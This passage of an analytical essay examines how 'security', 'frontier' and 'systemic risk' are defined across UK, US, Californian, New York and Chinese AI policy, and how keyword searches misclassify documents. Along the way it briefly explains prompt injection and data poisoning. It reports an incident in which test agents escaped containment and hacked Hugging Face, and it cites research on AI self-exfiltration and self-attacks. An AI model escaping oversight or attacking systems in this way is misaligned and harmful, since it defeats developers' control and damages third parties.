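"Security" usually means protection against someone who intends harm. Its senses differ in who intends the harm and what needs protecting, and a coder can usually find both in the surrounding sentences. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament debated between January and November 2026, provides examples of most of these senses. The bill updates the security duties of organisations that run essential services such as energy, transport and drinking water.

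- Sometimes the AI system itself needs protecting. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines AI security as the property of staying "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". Good clues are theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), poisoned training data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.
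- Other policies protect everyone else's computers from people who attack with AI's help. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that "AI enabled cyber attacks threaten our businesses and public institutions". The victims are hospitals, firms or government departments, and the text will probably mention vulnerabilities. Narayan reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 of them across 18 departments.
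- National security concerns threats to the state. The government's *Summary of the Bill* promises "a fundamental step change in the UK's national security". Foreign governments, armed forces and intelligence agencies are the signs to look for.
- Economic and supply-chain security is about whom a country depends on. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the official record of the January debate, lists a committee report called "Toward a new doctrine for economic security" as relevant. In June, Hansard shows, MPs debated a proposed review of "foreign state ownership or control" of organisations that the bill covers. Words such as "ownership", "vendor" and "procurement" identify this sense.
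- Crime prevention deals with offenders and their victims. de Wolfe, in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*, reported on a vote in the House of Lords to ban chatbots that promote terrorism, amid "calls to tighten security over terrorism fears". The clue is a criminal offence.
- Catastrophic misuse means deliberate harm on a mass scale, for example with a biological weapon that AI helped to design. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) lists "biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, and child sexual abuse" as the concerns of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The type of weapon and the number of possible victims are the best evidence of this sense, because the same list can include harms of any size.

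The first sense alone can produce many hits, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that security vulnerabilities are among the risks AI governance documents cover most. Spelling also affects the count. A search for the whole word "security" finds the British "cyber security" but misses the American "cybersecurity", which will make security seem more prominent in British documents than in American ones on the same subject. It also misses "biosecurity". A search for any word containing "security" catches all three, but it also catches agricultural biosecurity, such as rules on keeping diseases out of poultry farms.

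"National security" is the hardest of these phrases to classify because governments often place catastrophic risk under it. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in September 2026 ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. That description could refer to systems that help make weapons or to systems that leak military secrets. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was more explicit in a December speech, which Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* quotes as mentioning "potentially catastrophic risks". A coder who assumed that every mention of intelligence services concerned ordinary statecraft would misclassify that speech.

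A monetary threshold doesn't separate crime from catastrophe very well either. Miller notes in *Cyber security* that North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. That is more than the $1 billion in California's definition, but few people who worry about catastrophic AI risk have cryptocurrency theft in mind.

### Accidents and adversaries

The textbook distinction is that safety concerns accidents and security concerns adversaries. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* explains it with the example of Alice, who sends a message to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so she adds a checksum, a number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs, he knows something went wrong. This safety measure fails against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and calculates a new checksum to match. To detect her tampering, Alice and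 Bob need a code that depends on a key only they know.

The corrupted message may look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic and still be vulnerable to remote hacking, while a medical system can keep its records secret but still give biased advice. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* argues that clear terms would help funders and regulators match the remedy to the cause, with better testing for accidents and better defences against attacks.

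The distinction is less useful for counting documents on catastrophic risk, because both categories include possible catastrophes. Systems with the wrong goals fall under safety, and sabotage by hostile states falls under security.

There is also another way to draw the line. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, a paper on Chinese terminology whose English title is *Not All anquan Is the Same*, describes a proposal by the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby. They treat safety as a matter of what a system may do to its surroundings, and security as a matter of what the surroundings may do to the system. Zhao calls this a simple perspective rather than a complete definition. It gives the same answers as the test of intent in ordinary cases, but not in the ones that matter most here:

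| Case | Did a person intend the harm? | Which way does the harm run? |
|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car misjudges a wet road and crashes | No: safety | From the system outwards: safety |
| A spy steals a model's weights | Yes: security | Towards the system: security |
| A chatbot helps someone to make a pathogen | Yes: security | From the system outwards: safety |
| An AI agent escapes from a test and hacks another company | No: safety | Outwards for the developer, inwards for the victim: either |

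### Help with biological weapons

Biological misuse is even harder to place than the table suggests. The definition of security in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* covers attacks on the AI system, so it includes tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards and explaining how to make a pathogen. Someone who asks the same question of a downloaded model that has no safeguards hasn't attacked the system, even though the pathogen would be just as dangerous. The paper acknowledges that deciding whether a particular misuse is a failure of safety or of security is complicated.

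Policy texts use both "safety" and "security" for the same danger. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* included preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" in its definition of safety, and kept "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's code. By that definition, an AI that helps someone build a biological weapon is a safety problem. The AI Security Institute, which had "Safety" in its name until February 2025, works on the same danger as a security problem. An analyst who searches for "AI safety" will find the report's discussion of this danger but may well miss the institute's work on it, and the reverse is true of a search for "AI security".

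Searching for terms that name the weapon, such as "pathogen" or "biological weapon", avoids the difficulty. These terms have far fewer meanings than "safety" or "security", and their meanings don't depend on whether someone classes misuse as an accident, an attack or both.

### When the AI system is the attacker

The textbook distinction assumes that adversaries are people. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* lists malicious hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders. The list doesn't include AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, and the paper would count most such cases as safety problems because they result from misaligned objectives.

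An incident in July 2026 shows why this is awkward. OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) when they broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days, and 700 of them then carried out the attack. This was an accident for OpenAI but a break-in for Hugging Face, which needed the same defences that work against human intruders.

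The choice of word also affects who gets the blame. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* describes a dispute over calling such agents "rogue". Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable considers the label "a dangerous way of deflecting blame", presumably because it shifts responsibility from the developer to the agent. An official who shares that view has a reason to describe the same event as a product defect rather than an attack.

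The ambiguity arises in contracts. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can disclose or destroy information without malicious interference, and finds it unclear whether that is a "security incident", a product defect or an inherent limitation of the technology. A contract that requires a supplier to report security incidents might therefore not cover it.

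Cybersecurity agencies have mostly answered the question by including such failures in their work. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to have response plans for "agentic AI failures, misuse and loss of control". The guidance summarises a longer document on critical infrastructure and defence by agencies from five countries. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) notes that the longer document lists "behavior risks" alongside excessive privileges and poor configuration.

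This doesn't make the guidance a document on catastrophic risk. The NCSC's advice covers any agent that misunderstands its task or exceeds its scope, and the resulting harm could be as minor as a deleted folder. "Loss of control" is a better sign of attention to catastrophic risk than "security", but it also has an everyday sense, so a coder has to check whether anyone in the scenario described could still switch the system off.

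### What specialists in AI security mean by it

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, offer the closest thing to an agreed scope for the field. They consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts through interviews and a workshop, and asked them to rank areas of work by importance and cost-effectiveness. The resulting agenda covers protecting AI systems and how AI changes threats to everything else. It includes cases where "AI agents themselves become the threat vector".

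The agenda uses "security" for much of what other researchers call safety or alignment. One of its ten most important areas is proving mathematically that an AI system cannot take certain dangerous actions, such as copying itself or its data elsewhere without permission. The experts ranked work on "AI self-attacks", in which an advanced system attacks the infrastructure it runs on, fifth for cost-effectiveness. A search for "AI safety" could easily miss both areas, and someone classifying the research would misread them if they assumed that AI security meant protecting models from hackers.

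Gekker and colleagues name harmonised terminology as one of the field's priority areas, because people who use different terms have trouble working together, but the experts did not rank it among the ten most important. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, followed by better sharing of information on threats and incidents. Analysts should probably not wait for a standard taxonomy of AI security.

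The ranking reflects the views of a small group, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell security testing or tools for overseeing agents. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations could expand the market for these services. This is a reason to be cautious about the order of the priorities, but it matters less for what "security" covers. If companies sell protection against misbehaving agents as security, their customers and regulators are likely to use the word the same way.

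### One Chinese word for both

Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both safety and security. "AI safety" and "AI security" are both *rengong zhineng anquan*, so a translator of a policy document has to choose between them. The Center for AI Policy describes English as one of the few languages that separate the two ideas, so translating from other languages probably raises the same difficulty.

Suppose that 40 out of 200 Chinese policy documents contain *rengong zhineng anquan* and that the translator always writes "AI safety". An English search for that phrase gives a keyword estimate of 20%. If the translator always writes "AI security", the same search gives 0%. If a translator who writes "AI security" replaces one who writes "AI safety" midway through the period studied, the count will show a drop in Chinese attention to AI safety that year, even if the Chinese documents use the same term throughout.

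Official translations are too inconsistent to prevent this. Zhao mentions three Chinese standards for vehicle electronics whose Chinese titles use the term for "information security" but whose English titles use "cybersecurity". An English search for "information security" would miss all three.

Zhao's main concern is engineering. In one example, the makers of a self-driving car argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker could bypass the checks on software updates and install one that changes how the car perceives its surroundings. This is a security threat, but it defeats the safety argument. Zhao argues that if the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete and never demand evidence about the update system.

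Zhao proposes translating "security" as *anbao* (安保), or *anbao-xing* for the property of being secure, and keeping *anquan* for "safety". *Anbao* already refers to protective arrangements for people and institutions in diplomacy and public administration. Existing laws and standards would keep their names, and writers citing them would quote the official name and add the new term. Writers would also give the English word in brackets at first use and avoid using *anquan* by itself for "security" in titles, abstracts and keywords.

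Zhao considers established usage the strongest objection. "Network *anquan*" and "data *anquan*" appear in the names of Chinese laws, and engineers have built their standards and courses around such terms. Zhao replies that new papers and textbooks can start using *anbao* without anyone rewriting the old ones, and that the word will die out if it isn't useful. Some may find *anbao* an odd word for computing, but Zhao points out that "firewall" came from building and "sandbox" from children's play. Others object that safety and security are too closely connected to separate. Zhao thinks researchers must tell them apart before studying how they interact.

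These are reasonable answers, but Zhao gives only examples of confusion and doesn't measure how often it happens or how much harm it does. The proposal would also be slow to help policy analysts, because it is meant for scholars and engineers and deliberately exempts laws and standards, the documents an analyst wants to count. Even if officials adopted it, discussion of catastrophic risk would be split between two words. Zhao's glossary puts resistance to misuse under *anbao*, so a text on biological weapons would probably use that term, while one on systems with the wrong goals would still use *anquan*.

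For now, searching the Chinese originals is more reliable than searching translations. Longer terms can remove some of the ambiguity, because the Chinese words for "functional safety" and "network security" each have a settled meaning. *Rengong zhineng anquan* has no settled meaning, so someone who reads Chinese has to check what the document proposes to prevent.

### Loss of control in a cyber security bill

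On 12 October 2026 Narayan announced measures on the risks of advanced AI, including wider use of AI to find weaknesses in government systems, a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Narayan wrote that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill so that "AI cyber and loss of control risks are better understood and protected against". The ideas included reporting near misses and learning from incidents.

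An exact search for "safety" would find nothing in the written statement, which refers instead to the AI Security Institute, to "resilience" and to keeping people "safe". The same search would match an Infosecurity Magazine article on the minister's speech that day, but none of the article's three uses of "safety" is in its passage on loss of control. They appear in a link to a story about deepfakes, a remark on safety standards, and a quotation from a software executive.

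The government tabled its amendment a week later. Descriptions of it vary so much that a coder who relied on them might classify it in several different ways:

- Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how "AI cyber security incidents" happen and to prevent more of them.
- Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, calls it a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Smith opposes it, partly because Britain depends on foreign models and regulation may delay access to them.
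- Miller, who thinks the bill does too little, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all.

Telecompaper describes the amendment as ordinary cybersecurity, Smith says it regulates frontier developers, and Miller says it addresses loss of control. Only the text of the clause can show how accurate each description is. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, but it is mainly about companies' duty to tell customers about disruption, so a reader might not learn from it that the bill had anything to do with uncontrolled AI.

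Analysts have good reason to exclude cybersecurity from a count of catastrophic risk, because most hacking is far from catastrophic. But a rule that drops every document with "cyber" in its title would drop this bill, along with its provision on loss of control. A rule that classifies documents by their main subject would drop it too, because the bill is mostly about the duties of energy companies, transport operators and IT suppliers. Mondaq counted 64 amendments proposed by the government, and a coder would have to look at each of them to find the one on AI agents.

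Whether the provision belongs in the count depends on the definition. An estimate that lists loss of control as a separate category should include it. The case for inclusion is weaker if the harm must reach a high threshold. Failures in power or water supply could kill many people, and WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reported Narayan's warning that the consequences of failures or malicious use could become far more serious. But the clause may in practice apply to minor mishaps. Miller reports that when an MP asked for an example of what it would capture, the minister offered to write to her. An analyst could fairly exclude the provision because the harm is too small or too uncertain, but not because the bill's title contains the word "cyber".

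A search for stronger words, such as "catastrophic" or "superintelligent", would miss the government's own measure and find a backbench amendment to the same bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the amendment in May 2026 to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes the amendment's reference to "catastrophic risk", and reports that 11 MPs supported it and that the government had not endorsed it. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* includes "superintelligent AI" and systems that could "escape human oversight" among the causes of "AI security or operational emergencies".

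By the end of November, the government was using "safety" for the same concern. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham proposed an international agreement on "AI safety" based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. An analyst tracking the British government's response that autumn by searching for "safety" would find this announcement but miss the written statement from seven weeks earlier.

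## Sorting the meanings of "frontier"

"Frontier" describes how advanced a technology is. In AI policy it usually refers to the most capable general-purpose models. Unlike "safety" and "security", it doesn't imply that anything needs protecting, so a coder who finds "frontier model" in a document knows roughly which systems the document covers but not why.

Utah's HB 286, which failed in 2026, would have applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the largest of these developers would have had to publish a public safety plan. They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. The article calls HB 286 a "frontier AI bill", a label that fits both plans equally well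 even though their purposes are very different.

### From danger to computing power

The term originally implied harm. In their 2023 paper on regulating the most advanced models, Anderljung and colleagues used "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Under that definition, any document about frontier AI was about severe harm.

Later definitions no longer mentioned danger. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. The British government's discussion paper for the Bletchley Park summit that November used "frontier AI" for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The safety commitments that AI companies made at the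 next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, used almost the same wording. All these documents were largely about danger, but someone writing about another subject could now use the same definition.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a shift in international meetings away from safety and governance towards "sovereignty, investment, and adoption". A communiqué about investment may well mention frontier AI as often as one about weapons.

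Legislators needed a definition that companies could check. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, covered "dual-use foundation models" and described them partly by their dangers, such as making it easier for non-experts to obtain biological weapons. Until officials wrote a detailed rule, the order used a simpler threshold of more than 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had "Frontier" in its title but regulated "covered models".

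*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares these early definitions and explains that computing power appealed to legislators because developers can estimate it before training and regulators can verify it fairly easily. But computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for the risk, and the paper warns that definitions with several layers of proxies tend to stop matching their purpose. Treating the word "frontier" as a sign of catastrophic risk adds another proxy.

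### Definitions in use

The Seoul and Frontier Model Forum definitions define frontier models relative to other models. The definitions therefore never become obsolete, but the models that meet them change whenever somebody releases a better one. The Forum's version is so strict that, read literally, a model stops qualifying once it is itself an existing model. A 2026 paper on auditing AI companies avoids this problem by measuring how long a model lags behind the best ones, so models that are only slightly behind also count.

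California defines "frontier" by a fixed amount of computing used in training. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer", and one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer".

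SB 53 also uses "frontier" in its relative sense. In the opening findings, the legislature refers to "smaller companies behind the frontier" and acknowledges that their models may one day pose catastrophic risk too. To keep the legal definition in line with the relative sense, the law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition so that it applies to models that are actually at the frontier. The department invited comments on this until June 2026 and quoted the definition unchanged. Only the legislature can adopt a new definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general do so.

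New York changed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, after the governor signed it. The first version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also covered some smaller models if a developer had spent at least $5 million transferring a frontier model's abilities to them. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the final version replaced the spending test with California's test of $500 million in revenue. The final act defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A coder relying on a December 2025 article would therefore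 apply a test that is no longer in the law.

In both states, a developer's revenue determines whether it has the heavier duties, but not whether its model is a frontier model. This matters for classification because many of the duties that deal most directly with catastrophic risk apply only to large developers.

### One model, several answers

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The computing costs $80 million, which is all the company has ever spent on training such models. Its revenue last year was $200 million. At release, the model is eight months behind the best models.

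| Definition | Test | Is the model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Exceeds the most advanced existing models | No |
| Seoul commitments | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | No |
| Time behind the best | No more than one year (an assumed limit) | Yes |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Yes, but the developer isn't "large" |
| RAISE Act, final version | More than 10^26 operations | Yes, but the developer isn't "large" |
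| RAISE Act, as first signed | More than 10^26 operations and developer's computing costs above $100 million | No |
| SB 1047, final version | More than 10^26 operations and training cost above $100 million | No |

The answers can also change even if the model doesn't. If the best models keep improving, the company's model will be more than a year behind within about five months and will fail the time test. But it will still be a frontier model in California as long as the law's threshold stays the same, however outdated the model becomes.

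Suppose instead that the company had used a more efficient method to reach the same capabilities with 8 × 10^25 operations. Neither state's final law would cover the model, although the model could give the same help to someone making a pathogen. The model would still exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations.

Even where the answer is yes, SB 53 places only modest duties on this company. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Only a large frontier developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments. Two documents about "frontier developers" could therefore differ greatly in how much they concern catastrophic risk.

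### What California means by catastrophic risk

SB 53 is the California statute whose threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
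- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk must meet both parts of the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists the casualty threshold and the three kinds of behaviour as alternatives, which would make any escape from a developer's control a catastrophic risk even if nobody was hurt. A coder using the summary would have a much wider category than the statute's.

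The law also excludes risks from information publicly available in a similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The threshold changed during drafting, and the version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed required more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

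Some disasters that most people would call catastrophic fall outside the definition. If a person uses a frontier model to plan a cyberattack on a power grid and supervises the attack throughout, the deaths don't count, because the first item covers only four kinds of weapon and the second requires that no human meaningfully oversees the model. Harm that builds up over years doesn't count because the definition requires a single incident. It also requires a frontier model, so a pathogen made with help from a smaller model is excluded.

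Despite these gaps, "frontier" is a strong signal of attention to catastrophic risk in this law. Many of the main duties use the phrase "frontier AI framework", which the law defines as a developer's procedures "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A coder who looks up the definition will therefore see that it concerns mass harm. The same is broadly true of the RAISE Act, which Cooley says uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. However, SB 53 also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and a document about that alone would concern research infrastructure rather than catastrophic risk.

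### Where the word tells a coder little

United Nations bodies often use "frontier technologies" for a broad group of new technologies. UN Trade and Development, which advises developing countries, has included drones, gene editing, 3D printing and solar panels in this group alongside AI. A report on helping poor countries adopt these technologies will contain "frontier" and "AI" many times, but may mention no harm more serious than those countries falling behind.

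In industrial strategy, "frontier" often describes something a government wants more of. A ministry might offer cheap electricity to companies that train frontier models domestically. The text could use California's exact definition of a frontier model and still be about growth. "Investment", "competitiveness" and "talent" are good clues that a passage is about growth, while "assess", "mitigate" and "incident" suggest concern about the models. But a strategy can contain both kinds of passage, so one clue is rarely enough to classify the whole document.

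Documents on public-sector adoption use "frontier" for tools that officials want to buy or try out. The British pilots that used frontier models to find flaws in government software belong in this group, because the models served as a remedy, not as a source of risk. Sales material is even less informative, because a supplier can call a chatbot for tax offices "frontier AI" when it meets no definition of the term, and the phrase may then appear in the government's contract notice.

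Some hits have nothing to do with advanced models. The European Research Council funds what it calls frontier research, which can be about medieval trade, and in European documents a frontier is often a border. A rule on facial recognition at a border crossing might therefore match both "AI" and "frontier". Searching for "frontier model", "frontier AI" and "frontier developer" instead of the single word removes most of these hits, but doesn't separate laws on catastrophic risk from plans to buy or build frontier models.

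### What the titles of federal bills reveal

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes them as similar in structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

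Only one has "frontier" in its short name. The table includes three other proposals on powerful AI listed in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

| Proposal | "Frontier" in short name | "Safe" or "safety" in short name | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | No | Published risk plans, outside assessments, power to halt models |
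| MONITOR Act | No | No | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | No | "Safe" | Government testing inside companies, binding safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | No | Means of suspending or shutting down advanced systems |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No | No | Federal guidelines on tracking and controlling AI agents |
| Sanders and Casar's proposed ban | No | No | Permanent ban on superintelligent AI |

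If all six belong in a count of catastrophic risk, searching short names for "frontier" finds only one of them, and searching for "safety" finds none. The Stop Rogue AI Act is the most doubtful case, since a rogue agent may do very little damage, but leaving it out only raises the share found by "frontier" to one in five.

A search for "safe" would find the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act). It would also find the SAFE Bet Act, a sports betting bill listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

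An analyst who searched press releases would conclude that Congress was paying much more attention to the subject than one who searched bill names would. The headline of Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service reproduces, contains both "AI Safety" and "Frontier". *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, has "AI Safety" in its headline and describes the SAFE AI Act as setting requirements for "frontier artificial intelligence".

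The names are also a poor guide to how much each bill would do. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main proposals and the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. They clearly favour strong regulation, and someone more worried about cost might rank the bills differently, but the provisions differ greatly. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let a federal testing body limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight", which they think would amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research. That provision is about loss of control, but a coder couldn't tell that from the word "safe" or "frontier". Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

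The FRONTIER Act still deals directly with catastrophic risk. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's thresholds to define such risk, but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of dangerous behaviour. This would cover some of the human-directed attacks that SB 53 leaves out. The bill treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI over three years would have to publish risk plans. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would have to undergo outside assessments.

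A revised version of the bill is coming under the same name, so the analyst has to say which version the count uses. Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of the changes on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was not yet out. The July version would have barred states from adding certain duties of their own, whereas the revision would let more protective state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

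Searching the full text for "catastrophic risk" would avoid only some of the problems with titles. For example, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill among legislators. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model that threatens harm above California's thresholds, but its term for the danger evaluators must report is "imminent enumerated risk".

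### Flattery and the need for a target

Critics of the word "frontier" consider it hype. It suggests exploration and progress, so a company that calls its product a frontier model praises it even while warning about it. The companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum were defining a category for their own products. Some critics suspect that such companies welcome special rules because the rules confirm their importance and may keep smaller rivals out. OpenAI called for licensing of powerful frontier models in 2023, and Anthropic's draft bill would override certain state laws. But a company that sincerely feared its own technology might ask for much the same things, so these proposals don't prove a selfish motive.

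The usual defence is that a law on the most advanced models needs a narrow target. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that companies can't comply with a rule, and officials can't enforce it, unless both can tell which models it covers. If the boundary is vague, some developers will spend money complying with rules that don't apply to them, and others will break rules without knowing it. SB 53's findings give another reason, to avoid burdening smaller companies.

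This is a good argument for having a defined class, but it doesn't show that legislators need to call the class "frontier". Biden's executive order and SB 1047 used "dual-use foundation model" and "covered model" instead, and neither term is flattering. It is less clear whether such names would help an analyst. "Dual-use foundation model" is distinctive enough to search for, and few companies would use it in advertising. But "covered" appears in laws on every subject, so searching for it would be useless.

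A fixed threshold will miss more dangerous models as developers find ways to train them with less computing. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires officials to set the thresholds to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, but only lets them raise the thresholds. If a small company trained a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, officials could not bring the model under the act unless Congress changed the law.

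## Sorting the meanings of "systemic risk"

"Systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the danger that one failure will spread and bring down a whole system. European Union law also uses it for harm that spreads through very large online platforms and, in the AI Act, for dangers from the most capable AI models. Documents that use the phrase often cite a law or name a regulator, so a coder can usually tell these senses apart. The scope of the AI Act's sense is harder to determine because lawyers and researchers disagree about it.

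### Failures that spread between banks

The risk of a bank failing is systemic if the failure can bring down other banks, for example because they lent it money or because worried customers everywhere withdraw their savings. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the idea from research on the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others across the financial system, to the crisis of 2008.

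One of the most cited definitions, by Kaufman and Scott, is "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns in its individual parts. This wording would fit a power grid or a network of AI agents as well as a banking system. A later definition by Schwarcz describes the mechanism, in which one event starts a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

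The legal definition covers only finance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the stability of the EU's financial system, defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the real economy and the functioning of the internal market. Since a 2019 amendment, the economic harm can be limited to a single member state. The board's name can also cause false positives, because a case-insensitive search for "systemic risk" will match any document that mentions the board, even in a list of addressees.

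Words such as "contagion", "liquidity", "leverage" and "supervisor" are good clues to the financial sense. But central banks now write a great deal about AI, so their documents can match a search for both "AI" and "systemic risk". The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) opens with a standard description of its Financial Policy Committee, whose job is to "remove or reduce systemic risks". Because the report also has chapters on how companies pay for AI infrastructure and on the most advanced AI models, that description is enough to make it match the search.

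The November edition contains a warning about AI that closely fits the financial sense. The Bank of England wrote that the financing of AI investment was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and was deepening connections across the global financial system, making stress in one area more likely to spread to another. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Yet the edition's overall summary describes this danger without using the words "systemic risk", so a search of the summary for that term would miss it.

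The same summary says that recent incidents have illustrated the challenges of "aligning and controlling" AI agents. The Bank is concerned because these challenges make cyberattacks and operational failures a bigger threat to financial stability. A coder who discarded the report as a banking document would overlook a central bank's discussion of control over AI. But the harm the report describes is disruption to finance, so it doesn't fit easily among documents on loss of control. It belongs in a separate category, or outside the count if the threshold is high.

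Mentions of "systemic risk" in the financial sense can belong in a count of attention to catastrophic risk, depending on how the analyst defines it. A banking crisis can cause more than $1 billion in damage, so an analyst who defined catastrophic risk only by a damage threshold of that size would have to include ordinary banking regulation. An analyst who uses such a threshold should say whether financial losses count.

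### Harm on very large platforms

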